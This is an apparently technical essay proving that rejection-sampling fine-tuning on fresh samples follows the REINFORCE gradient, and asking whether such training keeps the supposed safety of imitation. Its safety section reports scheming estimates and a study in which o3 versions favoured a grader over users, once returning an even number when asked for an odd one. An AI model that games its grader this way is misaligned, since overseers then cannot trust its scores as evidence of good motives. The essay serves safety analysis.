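# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning as policy gradient with binary rewards, and what this means for the safety of imitation

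## The two training methods and the safety claim

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on its own answers. A developer has the model answer each question several times, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains the model to reproduce the ones that pass. The training step is ordinary imitation, the same as when people write the answers. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, belongs to a different family of methods, reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with higher rewards. Some AI safety researchers think imitation is the safer way to train a powerful system. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as imitation, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning is hard to classify.

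### Policies, imitation and reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y to any prompt x. This distribution is usually written π(y|x) and called the "policy", a term Lambert (2026) also uses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

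Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts an existing model's parameters to make chosen answers to a set of prompts more probable. It lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the training answers. An answer with probability 0.36 contributes −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If training raises its probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.11. Each update moves the parameters along the gradient of log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x. This is the direction in which the answer's log-probability rises fastest. Minimizing this loss is imitation of the demonstrator, the person or system that produced the answers. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answers are good, so if the demonstrator is a tutor whose worked solutions contain a mistake, the model learns the mistake too.

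Reinforcement learning needs no chosen answers. It needs a reward r(x, y), a number for whatever answer the model happened to produce, and it aims to raise the expected reward, meaning the average over answers drawn from the policy:

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over all answers y.

With a reward of 1 for approved answers and 0 for the rest, this sum is the probability that a sampled answer passes, or the acceptance rate, p. A model that gets a question right three times in eight on average has p = 0.375. Reinforcement learning on this reward pushes p toward 1. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs itself.

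### Eight samples, two procedures

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", to which the correct answer is 408. A verifier is whatever marks an answer approved (1) or not (0). In this case a short script will do, one that reads the last number in the answer and compares it with 408. For computer code the verifier might be a test suite, and for an essay a human rater. Suppose the model produces these eight samples:

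| Sample | Working | Final answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 |
| 2 | 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 |
| 3 | 425 − 17 | 408 | 1 |
| 4 | 320 + 68 | 388 | 0 |
| 5 | 340 + 78 | 418 | 0 |
| 6 | 330 + 78 | 408 | 1 |
| 7 | 240 + 158 | 398 | 0 |
| 8 | 425 − 27 | 398 | 0 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the eight samples from the model.
2. Run the verifier on each.
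3. Throw away the five samples marked 0.
4. Run supervised fine-tuning on samples 1, 3 and 6, lowering the average of −log π(y|x) over those three.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics. Lambert explains that a statistician who can't draw directly from a complicated distribution may draw from a simpler one and reject draws according to a rule. Lambert's recipe for language models replaces the yes-or-no verifier with a reward model, which is a second network that scores answers, and keeps the highest-scoring answers. Successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

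In sample 6, the model split the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and got both wrong (330 instead of 340, 78 instead of 68), but the two errors cancelled. The script checks only the final number, so fine-tuning reinforces this working along with the two sound ones. In *STaR*, an early application of this kind of filtering to a language model's reasoning, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) assume that workings that lead to correct answers are of better quality than workings that lead to wrong ones. That is plausible on average, but it can fail for individual samples.

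REINFORCE starts from the same eight samples and the same eight marks, which now serve as rewards. For each sample the training program computes the gradient of log π(y|x), multiplies it by the reward, and averages the eight products. It then moves the parameters a small step α along that average:

change in parameters = α · (1/8) · Σ rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x).

Five of the products are zero, so only samples 1, 3 and 6 affect the model. With fresh samples, the step has the same direction as a step of fine-tuning on those three. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, has an appendix titled "REINFORCE, without any baseline, is actually RFT", where "RFT" stands for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

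The baseline in that heading is a number that Williams's formula subtracts from the reward before the multiplication. With a baseline of 0.4, the approved samples would have a weight of 0.6 and the rejected ones −0.4, so the update would also make the rejected answers less probable. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, it reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a policy-gradient method called GRPO for its reasoning model R1. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as subtracting the mean reward of the samples for the same prompt, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. On the eight samples above, that gives each approved answer a weight of about 1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77.

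If all eight samples had been wrong, rejection-sampling fine-tuning would have had nothing to train on, and every term in the plain REINFORCE update would have been zero. Davis and Recht stress that the starting model must already succeed some of the time, and that no refinement of the policy gradient removes this requirement.

### Fresh samples, stale samples and rounds

Training is on-policy when every update uses answers drawn from the model as it is at that update. The eight samples are on-policy for the first update. After that update changes the parameters, the same samples are stale, because the current model might produce sample 3 more often or sample 8 less often. Lambert notes that the literature on preference tuning often uses "on-policy" more loosely, for any answers from the same edition of a model. The comparison with REINFORCE needs the strict sense, which, as Xiong and colleagues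 point out, means collecting new data after every gradient step.

Few developers go that far. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) presents the move from rejection sampling to REINFORCE partly as a change from resampling after a long run of updates on one batch to resampling after each update, or in practice after fewer than five. Zelikman and colleagues resampled much less often. They took 40 training steps in their first cycle of sampling and fine-tuning, and 20% more in each cycle after that, so nearly all of their updates used stale samples.

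Each cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is a round, and expert iteration consists of several rounds in a row. If the first round raises the acceptance rate on the multiplication prompt from 0.375 to 0.6, about five of the next eight samples will pass, and the second round trains on those. Developers differ in which model they fine-tune in later rounds. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes resetting, where each round trains the original model on the newest approved answers, from accumulating, where each round continues training the model from the previous round. Zelikman and colleagues reset to avoid overfitting. Accumulating is closer to REINFORCE, which always updates the current model.

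Changes to the policy accumulate over rounds, and researchers commonly measure the total change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, this is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose several rounds raise the acceptance rate on the prompt from 0.375 to 0.9. If we count only two outcomes, "right" and "wrong", the divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.375) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.625), or about 0.60 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The result depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them gives about 0.82 nats.

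### History

Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992 for neural networks in general. In 2017 Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration, in which an "apprentice" learns through self-play to imitate a slower "expert", and the improved apprentice then replaces the expert. Zelikman and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" of 2022. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its working, kept the workings that reached the correct answer, fine-tuned on them and repeated. For problems the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, then trained it on the resulting working as if there had been no hint. GPT-J initially solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions. After 16 rounds it reached 89.5% on additions of one to five digits, against 76.3% for a model trained without written working. The STaR paper already described the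 method as an approximation to a policy gradient. Three further versions followed in 2023: RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) from Dong and colleagues, ReST (reinforced self-training) from Google DeepMind, and rejection sampling fine-tuning, which Yuan and colleagues applied to mathematical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues abbreviated their method to "RFT", which now also stands for reinforcement fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues treat RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one algorithm, and call it arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

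### The claim that imitation is safer

The safety claim is that a model trained only to imitate is less likely to acquire dangerous goals or strategies than one trained to obtain reward.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a stronger claim about one kind of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that even a very advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be a conspicuously bad imitation. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible, and they advise regulators to restrict the planners without burdening the imitators.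 The comparative claim is weaker because it requires only that imitation carry less risk than training for reward, even if the risk from imitation is serious.

Much of the worry about reward concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a roughly 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level and aware of its own situation, if developers trained it with the standard methods of the time on varied, long, real-world tasks. His basic reason is that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to do well in training, while the harmless goals that would do so are much more specific.

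Training on outcomes attracts particular suspicion because the reward depends on the result, whatever the motive behind it. Long tasks may add to the risk by instilling long-term goals, and Carlsmith suggests shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to reduce it. He uses "reward" loosely, for whatever feedback signal determines the updates, and says explicitly that this includes training without reinforcement learning. So imitation isn't exempt from his argument just because its loss function has a different name.

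*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that training for reward can teach a model to please its grader. The researchers examined successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They gave the models opposing beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what users or developers wanted, and the later versions sided with the grader more often. In a simpler example, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, found a note indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and returned 4. Pleasing a grader is not the same as scheming, since a model may want the approval for its own sake, but in either case a good score on a safety test becomes weaker evidence of good motives.

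Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly on either side of the comparison. It trains with cross-entropy loss on a list of texts to copy, which makes it look like imitation. But the model itself writes those texts, a verifier selects them by outcome, and nothing requires an approved answer to resemble what a person would have written. A regulator who followed Cohen and Hutter would have to classify the method, and the result would depend on whether the rule was based on the loss function or the origin of the data. The method should share the safety of imitation if that safety comes from the loss, but there is no obvious reason to expect the method to share it if it comes from having a human demonstrator.

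The selection can happen without any developer planning it. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out that people tend to publish the model answers that worked for them, and developers then train the next model on text collected from the web. Their example is GPT-3.5, whose training data included text that users had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share. The users act as the verifier, and their choices amount to an implicit reward that might conflict with the model's safety training.

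## Why training on approved answers gives the policy gradient

On the eight multiplication samples, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and REINFORCE moved the parameters in the same direction. The same is true for any prompt and any verifier that gives a yes-or-no mark, and the proof is short.

### The derivation

The derivation starts from the expected reward on a prompt x:

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over all answers y.

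Changing the parameters changes the probabilities π(y|x). It doesn't change the rewards, because the verifier gives a particular answer the same mark whichever model wrote it. So the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, since a language model has far too many possible answers. A program can only sample from the model, and sampling estimates averages in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability. The sum above doesn't have that form yet. To get it there, note that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity inside, divided by that quantity. This means ∇ log π = ∇π / π, or ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Davis and Recht call this a "trivial equality from calculus", and REINFORCE rests on it. Substituting gives

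∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) = E[r · ∇ log π],

where E stands for the average over answers drawn from the model. Now the program can draw N answers and compute

g = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x).

This is the REINFORCE estimate. Any single batch gives a noisy value of g, but the expected value of g is ∇J.

Next, let every reward be 0 or 1. The rejected answers drop out of the sum. If N₊ of the N answers pass, what remains is

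g = (1/N) · Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x), summed over the N₊ approved answers.

Supervised fine-tuning on those same N₊ answers lowers their cross-entropy loss, L. A step downhill on L goes in the direction

−∇L = (1/N₊) · Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x), summed over the same N₊ answers.

The two sums are identical, and only the number in front differs:

−∇L = (N/N₊) · g.

For the multiplication samples, N/N₊ is 8/3, so at equal learning rates the fine-tuning step is about 2.7 times as long as the REINFORCE step. With plain gradient descent, dividing the fine-tuning learning rate by 8/3 gives the same parameters as REINFORCE.

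The result holds under three conditions. The samples must come from the current model, because E is an average over that model's answers. For the same reason, the result covers only one update per batch. Finally, the same scale factor must apply to the whole batch. If a batch covers many prompts and the loss averages over all approved answers together, the factor is N/N₊ for every prompt, and the update keeps the direction of the policy gradient. Averaging within each prompt first gives each prompt its own factor, which can change the direction.

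The equality holds for any verifier that marks each answer 0 or 1, even if some marks are wrong, because the derivation uses no other property of the verifier. The verifier could be a careful test suite, a tired human rater, or a web user deciding whether to post an answer.

### One prompt with three answers

We can check the equality by hand with a small example. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Answer A reaches the correct result by sound reasoning and has probability 0.3. Answer B reaches the correct result by a shortcut, such as a rule of thumb that happens to work on this problem, and has probability 0.1. Answer C is wrong and has probability 0.6. The verifier checks only the result, so it approves A and B, and the acceptance rate p is 0.4.

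The model stores one adjustable number per answer, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of about −1.20, −2.30 and −0.51 give the probabilities above. For a sampled answer, the component of ∇ log π for that answer's own logit is 1 minus the answer's probability, and the component for each other logit is minus the probability of that logit's answer.

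| Sampled answer | Probability | Reward | ∇ log π on the logits of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | (0.7, −0.1, −0.6) |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | (−0.3, 0.9, −0.6) |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | (−0.3, −0.1, 0.4) |

For the gradient of the expected reward, weight each row by its probability and its reward:

0.3 · (0.7, −0.1, −0.6) + 0.1 · (−0.3, 0.9, −0.6) = (0.18, 0.06, −0.24).

For fine-tuning, the training set contains only approved answers. In a large sample, three quarters of them are A and one quarter are B:

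0.75 · (0.7, −0.1, −0.6) + 0.25 · (−0.3, 0.9, −0.6) = (0.45, 0.15, −0.60).

Each entry is exactly 2.5 (1/0.4) times the corresponding entry of the reward gradient. In general, N/N₊ approaches 1/p as the number of samples grows.

A step of size 1 along the reward gradient changes the probabilities to about 0.383 for A, 0.113 for B and 0.504 for C, and a fine-tuning step of size 0.4 gives the same result. The acceptance rate rises from 0.40 to about 0.50. The shortcut becomes more likely along with the sound answer because the verifier accepts both. This single step doesn't show how the balance between A and B changes over many rounds.

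The probability of answer C falls the most, although C isn't in the training set and the fine-tuning loss has no term for it. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever A and B gain must come from C. Filtering is therefore no gentler than a method that explicitly penalizes failed answers, since both make those answers less likely by the same amount on average.

In a real model, answers share billions of parameters instead of each having its own logit, so an update toward A may also raise the probability of a wrong answer that resembles A. The equality still holds, because both methods use the chain rule in the same way to convert a gradient on the logits into a gradient on the parameters. If one logit gradient is 2.5 times the other, the parameter gradients also differ by a factor of 2.5.

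### Failed answers and baselines

Most descriptions of reinforcement learning have the model learning from its failures as well as its successes, which makes filtering look like a different kind of training. A baseline b does bring the failures in, because it gives them the weight −b instead of 0. The expected gradient changes by −b · E[∇ log π], and that average is always zero:

E[∇ log π] = Σ π · ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0.

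The three-answer table shows that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because its rows, weighted by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, add up to (0, 0, 0). With a baseline of 0.4, approved answers have a weight of 0.6 and contribute (0.108, 0.036, −0.144) on average. C, the failed answer, has a weight of −0.4 and contributes (0.072, 0.024, −0.096). The total is still (0.18, 0.06, −0.24), but two fifths of it now comes from failed answers.

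Williams proved this in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) for every baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output. He also showed that an existing rule for learning machines, "linear reward-inaction", was REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Under this rule, a machine choosing between two actions becomes more likely to repeat an action that succeeded and doesn't change after one that failed. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies the same rule to language.

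Giving failures a reward of 0 is only a convention. If approved answers get +1 and the rest get −1, the expected reward is 2p − 1 and its gradient is twice that of p, so the direction is the same. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) notes that with these rewards, throwing away the failures is equivalent to using a baseline of −1, which turns the rewards into 2 and 0.

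GRPO's baseline slightly violates Williams's condition, because the group mean it subtracts includes the reward of the answer being scored. This only multiplies the expected gradient by a constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it rescales each prompt's gradient by a different amount.

A baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimate is. In the three-answer example, the variance of a single-sample estimate (its average squared distance from the true gradient) is about 0.29 without a baseline and about 0.07 with a baseline of 0.4. A developer who filters spends compute generating failed answers that contribute nothing to training, which Le Roux and colleagues call "wasted inference".

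So ignoring failures changes the noise in the update but not its average direction. The noise can still have lasting effects. Williams notes that the reward-inaction rule always settles on a single action, which may be the worse one even though the average step favors the better one. He compares this to a random walk that drifts toward one barrier but sometimes gets absorbed at the other. In the simulations he surveys, a baseline that tracked recent rewards greatly sped up learning and sometimes changed the behavior qualitatively. His theorem also assumes that samples come from the current policy. Le Roux and colleagues show that when samples come from an older policy, the baseline does change what the training optimizes.

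*NFT* (2025) describes supervised training on both correct and incorrect answers, and proves that its gradient equals GRPO's when the samples are fresh. So whether a method uses incorrect answers doesn't determine whether it is imitation or reinforcement learning.

### Credit within an answer

The verifier gives one mark to a whole answer, but the answer's log-probability is a sum with one term for each token:

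log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens yₜ.

Multiplying the sum by the reward multiplies every term by the same number. If the answer passes, each of its tokens has a coefficient of 1, whether the token was useful, filler or a mistake. In sample 6 of the multiplication example, the incorrect "330" and "78" get the same coefficient as the correct "408". Williams says that on multi-step tasks REINFORCE spreads credit or blame uniformly over all the earlier steps, which he considers one reason it learns so slowly there.

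Every token in an approved answer has the same coefficient, but training pushes harder on the tokens the model thought less likely. The gradient on a token's own logit is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.05 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 for one it gave 0.05. If an approved answer contains an unusual, mistaken step, that step may therefore shift the model more than all the routine text around it.

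Over many samples most of these accidents cancel. Consider the first step of an answer as a single choice among several options. If the model takes option k with probability q, and a fraction a of the answers that begin with k pass, then the expected push on k's logit under the reward gradient is

q · (a − p).

Training pushes an option up if answers containing it pass more often than average, and down if they pass less often. (For the three whole answers, the formula correctly gives 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18, 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.6 · (−0.4) = −0.24.) Suppose 37.5% of all workings reach 408, one in ten starts with the false step 17 × 20 = 330, and 5% of those that start this way still reach 408 through a second error. The expected push on the false step is 0.1 · (0.05 − 0.375), or about −0.03. Each approved answer that starts with "330" makes the mistake more likely, but the much more numerous approved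 answers that start with "340" reduce its probability by more in total. An opening phrase unrelated to the result has a = p, so its expected push is zero.

The cancellation works only against mistakes that lower the acceptance rate. For a shortcut that reliably passes the filter, a is well above p, so training reinforces it. More samples make that reinforcement more reliable, because averaging removes the filter's random errors but not its systematic ones.

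### Earlier statements of the equality

Researchers have stated this result several times, with varying precision. Benhamou (2019) proved a general version before anyone applied it to filtered language-model answers. He recast the policy gradient as supervised learning with a cross-entropy loss, in which discounted rewards (rewards that count for less the later they arrive) replace the true labels.

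Zelikman and colleagues made the connection for language models in the 2022 STaR paper. They treat the written working and the final answer as one sample, set the reward to 1 if the answer matches the key and to 0 otherwise, and apply the log-derivative step. A reward of 0 removes the gradient of every failed working, which they identify with the filtering step of their algorithm. They correctly claim only that STaR approximates the policy gradient. It reuses each batch for many updates, and it decodes greedily, always taking the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, which reduces the noise but skews which workings the model explores. The workings that the model wrote with the correct answer as a hint depart further from the derivation, because they aren't samples from π(y|x).

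*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, puts several training methods into one formula. Each method moves the parameters along ∇ log π for every token of an answer, multiplied by a "gradient coefficient", and the methods differ in where the answers come from and what the coefficient is. Four of its entries bear on the equality:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Coefficient on each token |
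|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Human-selected data | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model as it was before this training | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current model | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| GRPO | The current model | Reward relative to the group, plus a term that keeps the model near a reference model |

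The third row is REINFORCE with binary rewards, except that the formula divides each answer's sum by the number of tokens in the answer. If one approved answer has 50 tokens and another has 200, each token of the shorter one counts four times as much, whereas REINFORCE would count them equally. The match is therefore exact only if all the approved answers have the same length. To fit GRPO into the formula, *DeepSeekMath* assumes a single update after each round of sampling, which is the freshness condition again.

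*DeepSeekMath* concludes that all of these methods, including supervised fine-tuning on human data, are direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning. *LaViDa-R1* (2026), a paper on models that generate text and images by diffusion, similarly derives four methods as policy gradients with special weights: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, training on preferred and dispreferred pairs of the model's own answers, and training toward the best of several answers the model has produced. A framework this broad is useful for designing algorithms, but it can't help with the safety question because it also covers plain copying of human text, which the safety arguments contrast with reinforcement learning. The equality derived above is narrower and more informative. When the model trains on its own fresh samples, the update follows the gradient of the verifier's acceptance rate, whereas fine-tuning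 on a fixed set of human answers generally doesn't follow the gradient of any acceptance rate and instead makes the model more like the people who wrote them.

Corrêa and colleagues give the cleanest statement of this result in their Proposition 1, where they prove that fine-tuning on valid answers and REINFORCE with binary rewards have identical update directions. Their proof follows the derivation above. It sums over tokens without dividing by length, which avoids *DeepSeekMath*'s complication, and it derives the factor N₊/N explicitly. A second proposition extends the analysis to stale samples. The proof covers the yes-or-no filter but not their procedure's additional rule of keeping only the shortest valid plan for each task. Under that rule, whether a plan stays in the training set depends on which other plans the models found, so a fixed reward of 0 or 1 can't represent it.

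*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a weaker argument. It uses rewards of +1 and −1 and assumes that, at the steps where a correct and an incorrect answer differ, the two gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the correct answer can stand in for both. This is rarely true. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, raising the right option's log-probability pushes its logit up by 0.1, while lowering the wrong option's log-probability pushes it up by 0.9. The two are equal only when each option has a probability of 0.5. The assumption is also unnecessary, since the baseline argument removes the failed answers without it. The paper presents its method as self-improvement without reinforcement learning, but also calls fine-tuning on correct outputs an implicit form of reinforcement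 learning.

*RL-STaR* (2024), a theoretical study of STaR, grants that the method looks like a policy gradient run on previously collected samples, but maintains that the training dynamics "differ fundamentally". It argues that existing convergence proofs for policy gradients are about maximizing expected return, while STaR draws on what a pretrained model already knows and can gradually suppress wrong intermediate steps without rewarding individual steps. This is a fair point about STaR over many rounds, with its resets and repeated use of each batch, and a proof about one update can't answer it. But a policy gradient with a single reward at the end of the answer can also suppress wrong steps, because the expected push it gives a step, q · (a − p), is negative if that step makes approval less likely than average.

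## Where the equality stops holding

The proof covers a single update on fresh samples, with one scale factor for the whole batch. Few training runs meet these conditions, because developers average within each prompt, reuse a batch for many updates, add penalties, or keep only the best answer. We can work out what the training optimizes under each of these changes. Some only alter how much each prompt counts, while others turn the method into imitation of a fixed source.

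### How much each prompt counts

Suppose a developer keeps sampling on each prompt until B answers pass, then fine-tunes on those B answers. Easy and hard prompts now contribute equally many answers. Each approved answer y has probability π(y|x)/p of filling any one of the B places, so the expected gradient for the prompt is

Σ (π(y|x)/p) · ∇ log π(y|x) = (1/p) · Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇p/p = ∇ log p, summed over the approved answers y.

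Davis and Recht show that this procedure does gradient ascent on log p, where p is a prompt's acceptance rate, whereas REINFORCE does gradient ascent on p. The two gradients point in the same direction on any one prompt, but this procedure weights each prompt by an extra factor of 1/p. That factor is 100 for a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.01 and about 1.1 for a prompt with a rate of 0.9.

More often, a developer draws a fixed number of samples per prompt, M, and averages over whichever ones pass. If at least one passes, the expected gradient is ∇p/p as before. If none passes, the prompt contributes nothing. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^M, so the expected gradient overall is

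((1 − (1 − p)^M) / p) · ∇p.

With M = 1, the weight in front of ∇p is 1, and the method is plain REINFORCE. As M grows, the weight approaches 1/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same weight and points out that drawing more samples changes the objective itself, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise. For example, *ANCORA* (2026) notes that the only success in a batch of eight samples counts eight times as much as it would in REINFORCE.

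GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are 0 or 1. With the exact mean and standard deviation, its weight on ∇p would be 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 · arcsin √p, so GRPO roughly does gradient ascent on arcsin √p. In practice it estimates both from a small group of samples, and Davis and Recht's general formula then gives much flatter weights. The table compares the weight on ∇p under each rule.

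| Acceptance rate p | REINFORCE | Average over passes, M = 8 | Sample until B pass (log p) | GRPO, exact statistics | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.7 | 100 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.7 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 2.6 |

With groups of eight, GRPO's weights vary by a factor of only about 1.4. Between GRPO and filtering with a per-prompt average, GRPO is closer to plain REINFORCE in how it spreads effort over prompts, and it is also the one people call reinforcement learning.

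Researchers disagree about how much the weighting matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p, because a sufficiently flexible model maximizes them all by giving only approved answers. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports large practical differences. In one experiment, which trained a small model for 9,000 updates to find paths through mazes, averaging over successes with 4 samples per maze beat a REINFORCE variant with 128. These findings don't contradict Davis and Recht, who allow that the choice may affect the course of training, and training usually stops well before the optimum.

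Which method looks biased depends on the objective used as the standard. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude that both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with binary rewards favor easy questions. They consider filtering that pools all the approved answers without averaging per prompt, and they use log p as the standard. Since ∇p = p · ∇ log p, REINFORCE favors easy prompts relative to maximizing log p, which would itself appear to favor hard prompts if p were the standard.

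For safety, the main concern with a heavy weight on hard prompts is verifier error. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves 1% of wrong answers. Then about 1% of approvals are mistaken on a prompt the model truly solves half the time, compared with about 91% on a prompt it truly solves one time in a thousand. The log p objective gives the second prompt a weight of about 91, against about 2 for the first, so it concentrates training on the prompts where approvals are least reliable. The weight is always positive, though, so training on fresh samples optimizes for the verifier's approval whatever weighting is chosen.

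### Old samples

After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current model. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each answer's gradient by π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), where π_old is the policy that produced the samples. The old probabilities cancel:

Σ π_old · (π/π_old) · r · ∇ log π = Σ π · r · ∇ log π.

The correction is exact on average but very noisy for long answers, because the weight is a product with one factor per token. If each of 200 tokens is just 2% more likely under the current model than under the old one, the weight is about 52, and a few such answers can dominate a batch.

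Rejection-sampling fine-tuning normally leaves the weight out, which gives the training a fixed target. Cross-entropy on a set of old approved answers is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution they came from, which is the old policy restricted to approved answers. For the earlier prompt with a sound answer A (probability 0.3), a shortcut B (0.1) and a wrong answer C (0.6), the target is 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C. Further epochs on the same batch bring the model closer to this target, or to the particular answers in the batch if there are few of them. This is ordinary imitation, with the earlier model's approved answers as the demonstrations.

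The fixed target can even reverse the direction of an update. Suppose later rounds have moved the model to 0.8 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C, and the developer still trains on the first round's approved answers:

| Update direction | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, fresh samples | +0.040 | +0.0075 | −0.0475 |
| Fine-tuning on first-round answers | −0.050 | +0.100 | −0.050 |

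The policy gradient raises the probability of the sound answer more than that of the shortcut. Fine-tuning on the old approved answers lowers the probability of the sound answer, because the model now gives it more often than it appears in that set.

Many pipelines mix old and new answers. Corrêa and colleagues analyze such mixtures in their Proposition 2. If a fraction λ of the approved answers comes from an older policy, they show, fine-tuning on the mixture acts like REINFORCE with an effective reward proportional to

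(1 − λ) + λ · π_old(y|x)/π(y|x)

for each approved answer. The ratio here is the inverse of the importance weight. Instead of correcting for the age of the data, fine-tuning gives extra reward to approved answers that the model has since become less inclined to produce.

The proof also leaves out a constant, the current model's overall acceptance rate divided by the old one's. In the example that constant is 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4. If half the data is old, including the constant gives an effective reward of about 0.95 for A and 1.29 for B. Omitting it gives 0.69 and 0.83, which understates the influence of the old data.

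Corrêa and colleagues conclude that their whole procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, but this uses the term loosely. In REINFORCE the reward depends on the answer, whereas here it also depends on how the model has changed since the data was collected. Their experiments were further from on-policy training than the proposition suggests. For each new generation, they fine-tuned the original base model on traces from all earlier generations, so most of the traces came from models other than the one they were updating.

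An older line of work gives a better account of what training on stale answers achieves. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π/π_old gives

p = Σ π_old · (π/π_old) ≥ Σ π_old · (1 + ln(π/π_old)), summed over the approved answers.

Training can change only one term on the right-hand side, Σ π_old · ln π, and fine-tuning on the old approved answers increases exactly this term, which raises a lower bound on the acceptance rate. The bound equals the true rate at π = π_old, so any increase from that point guarantees a higher acceptance rate on the training prompts. The guarantee is loose. In the three-answer example, the bound starts at 0.40 and peaks at about 0.77, when the model reaches its target and the true acceptance rate is 1.

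*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) credits Dayan and Hinton (1997) with linking supervised learning to reinforcement learning through such weights, and Peters and Schaal (2007) with the regression framework it uses. The paper states the bound without its constants. That version is true but trivial, because an acceptance rate is never negative and an average log-probability is never positive.

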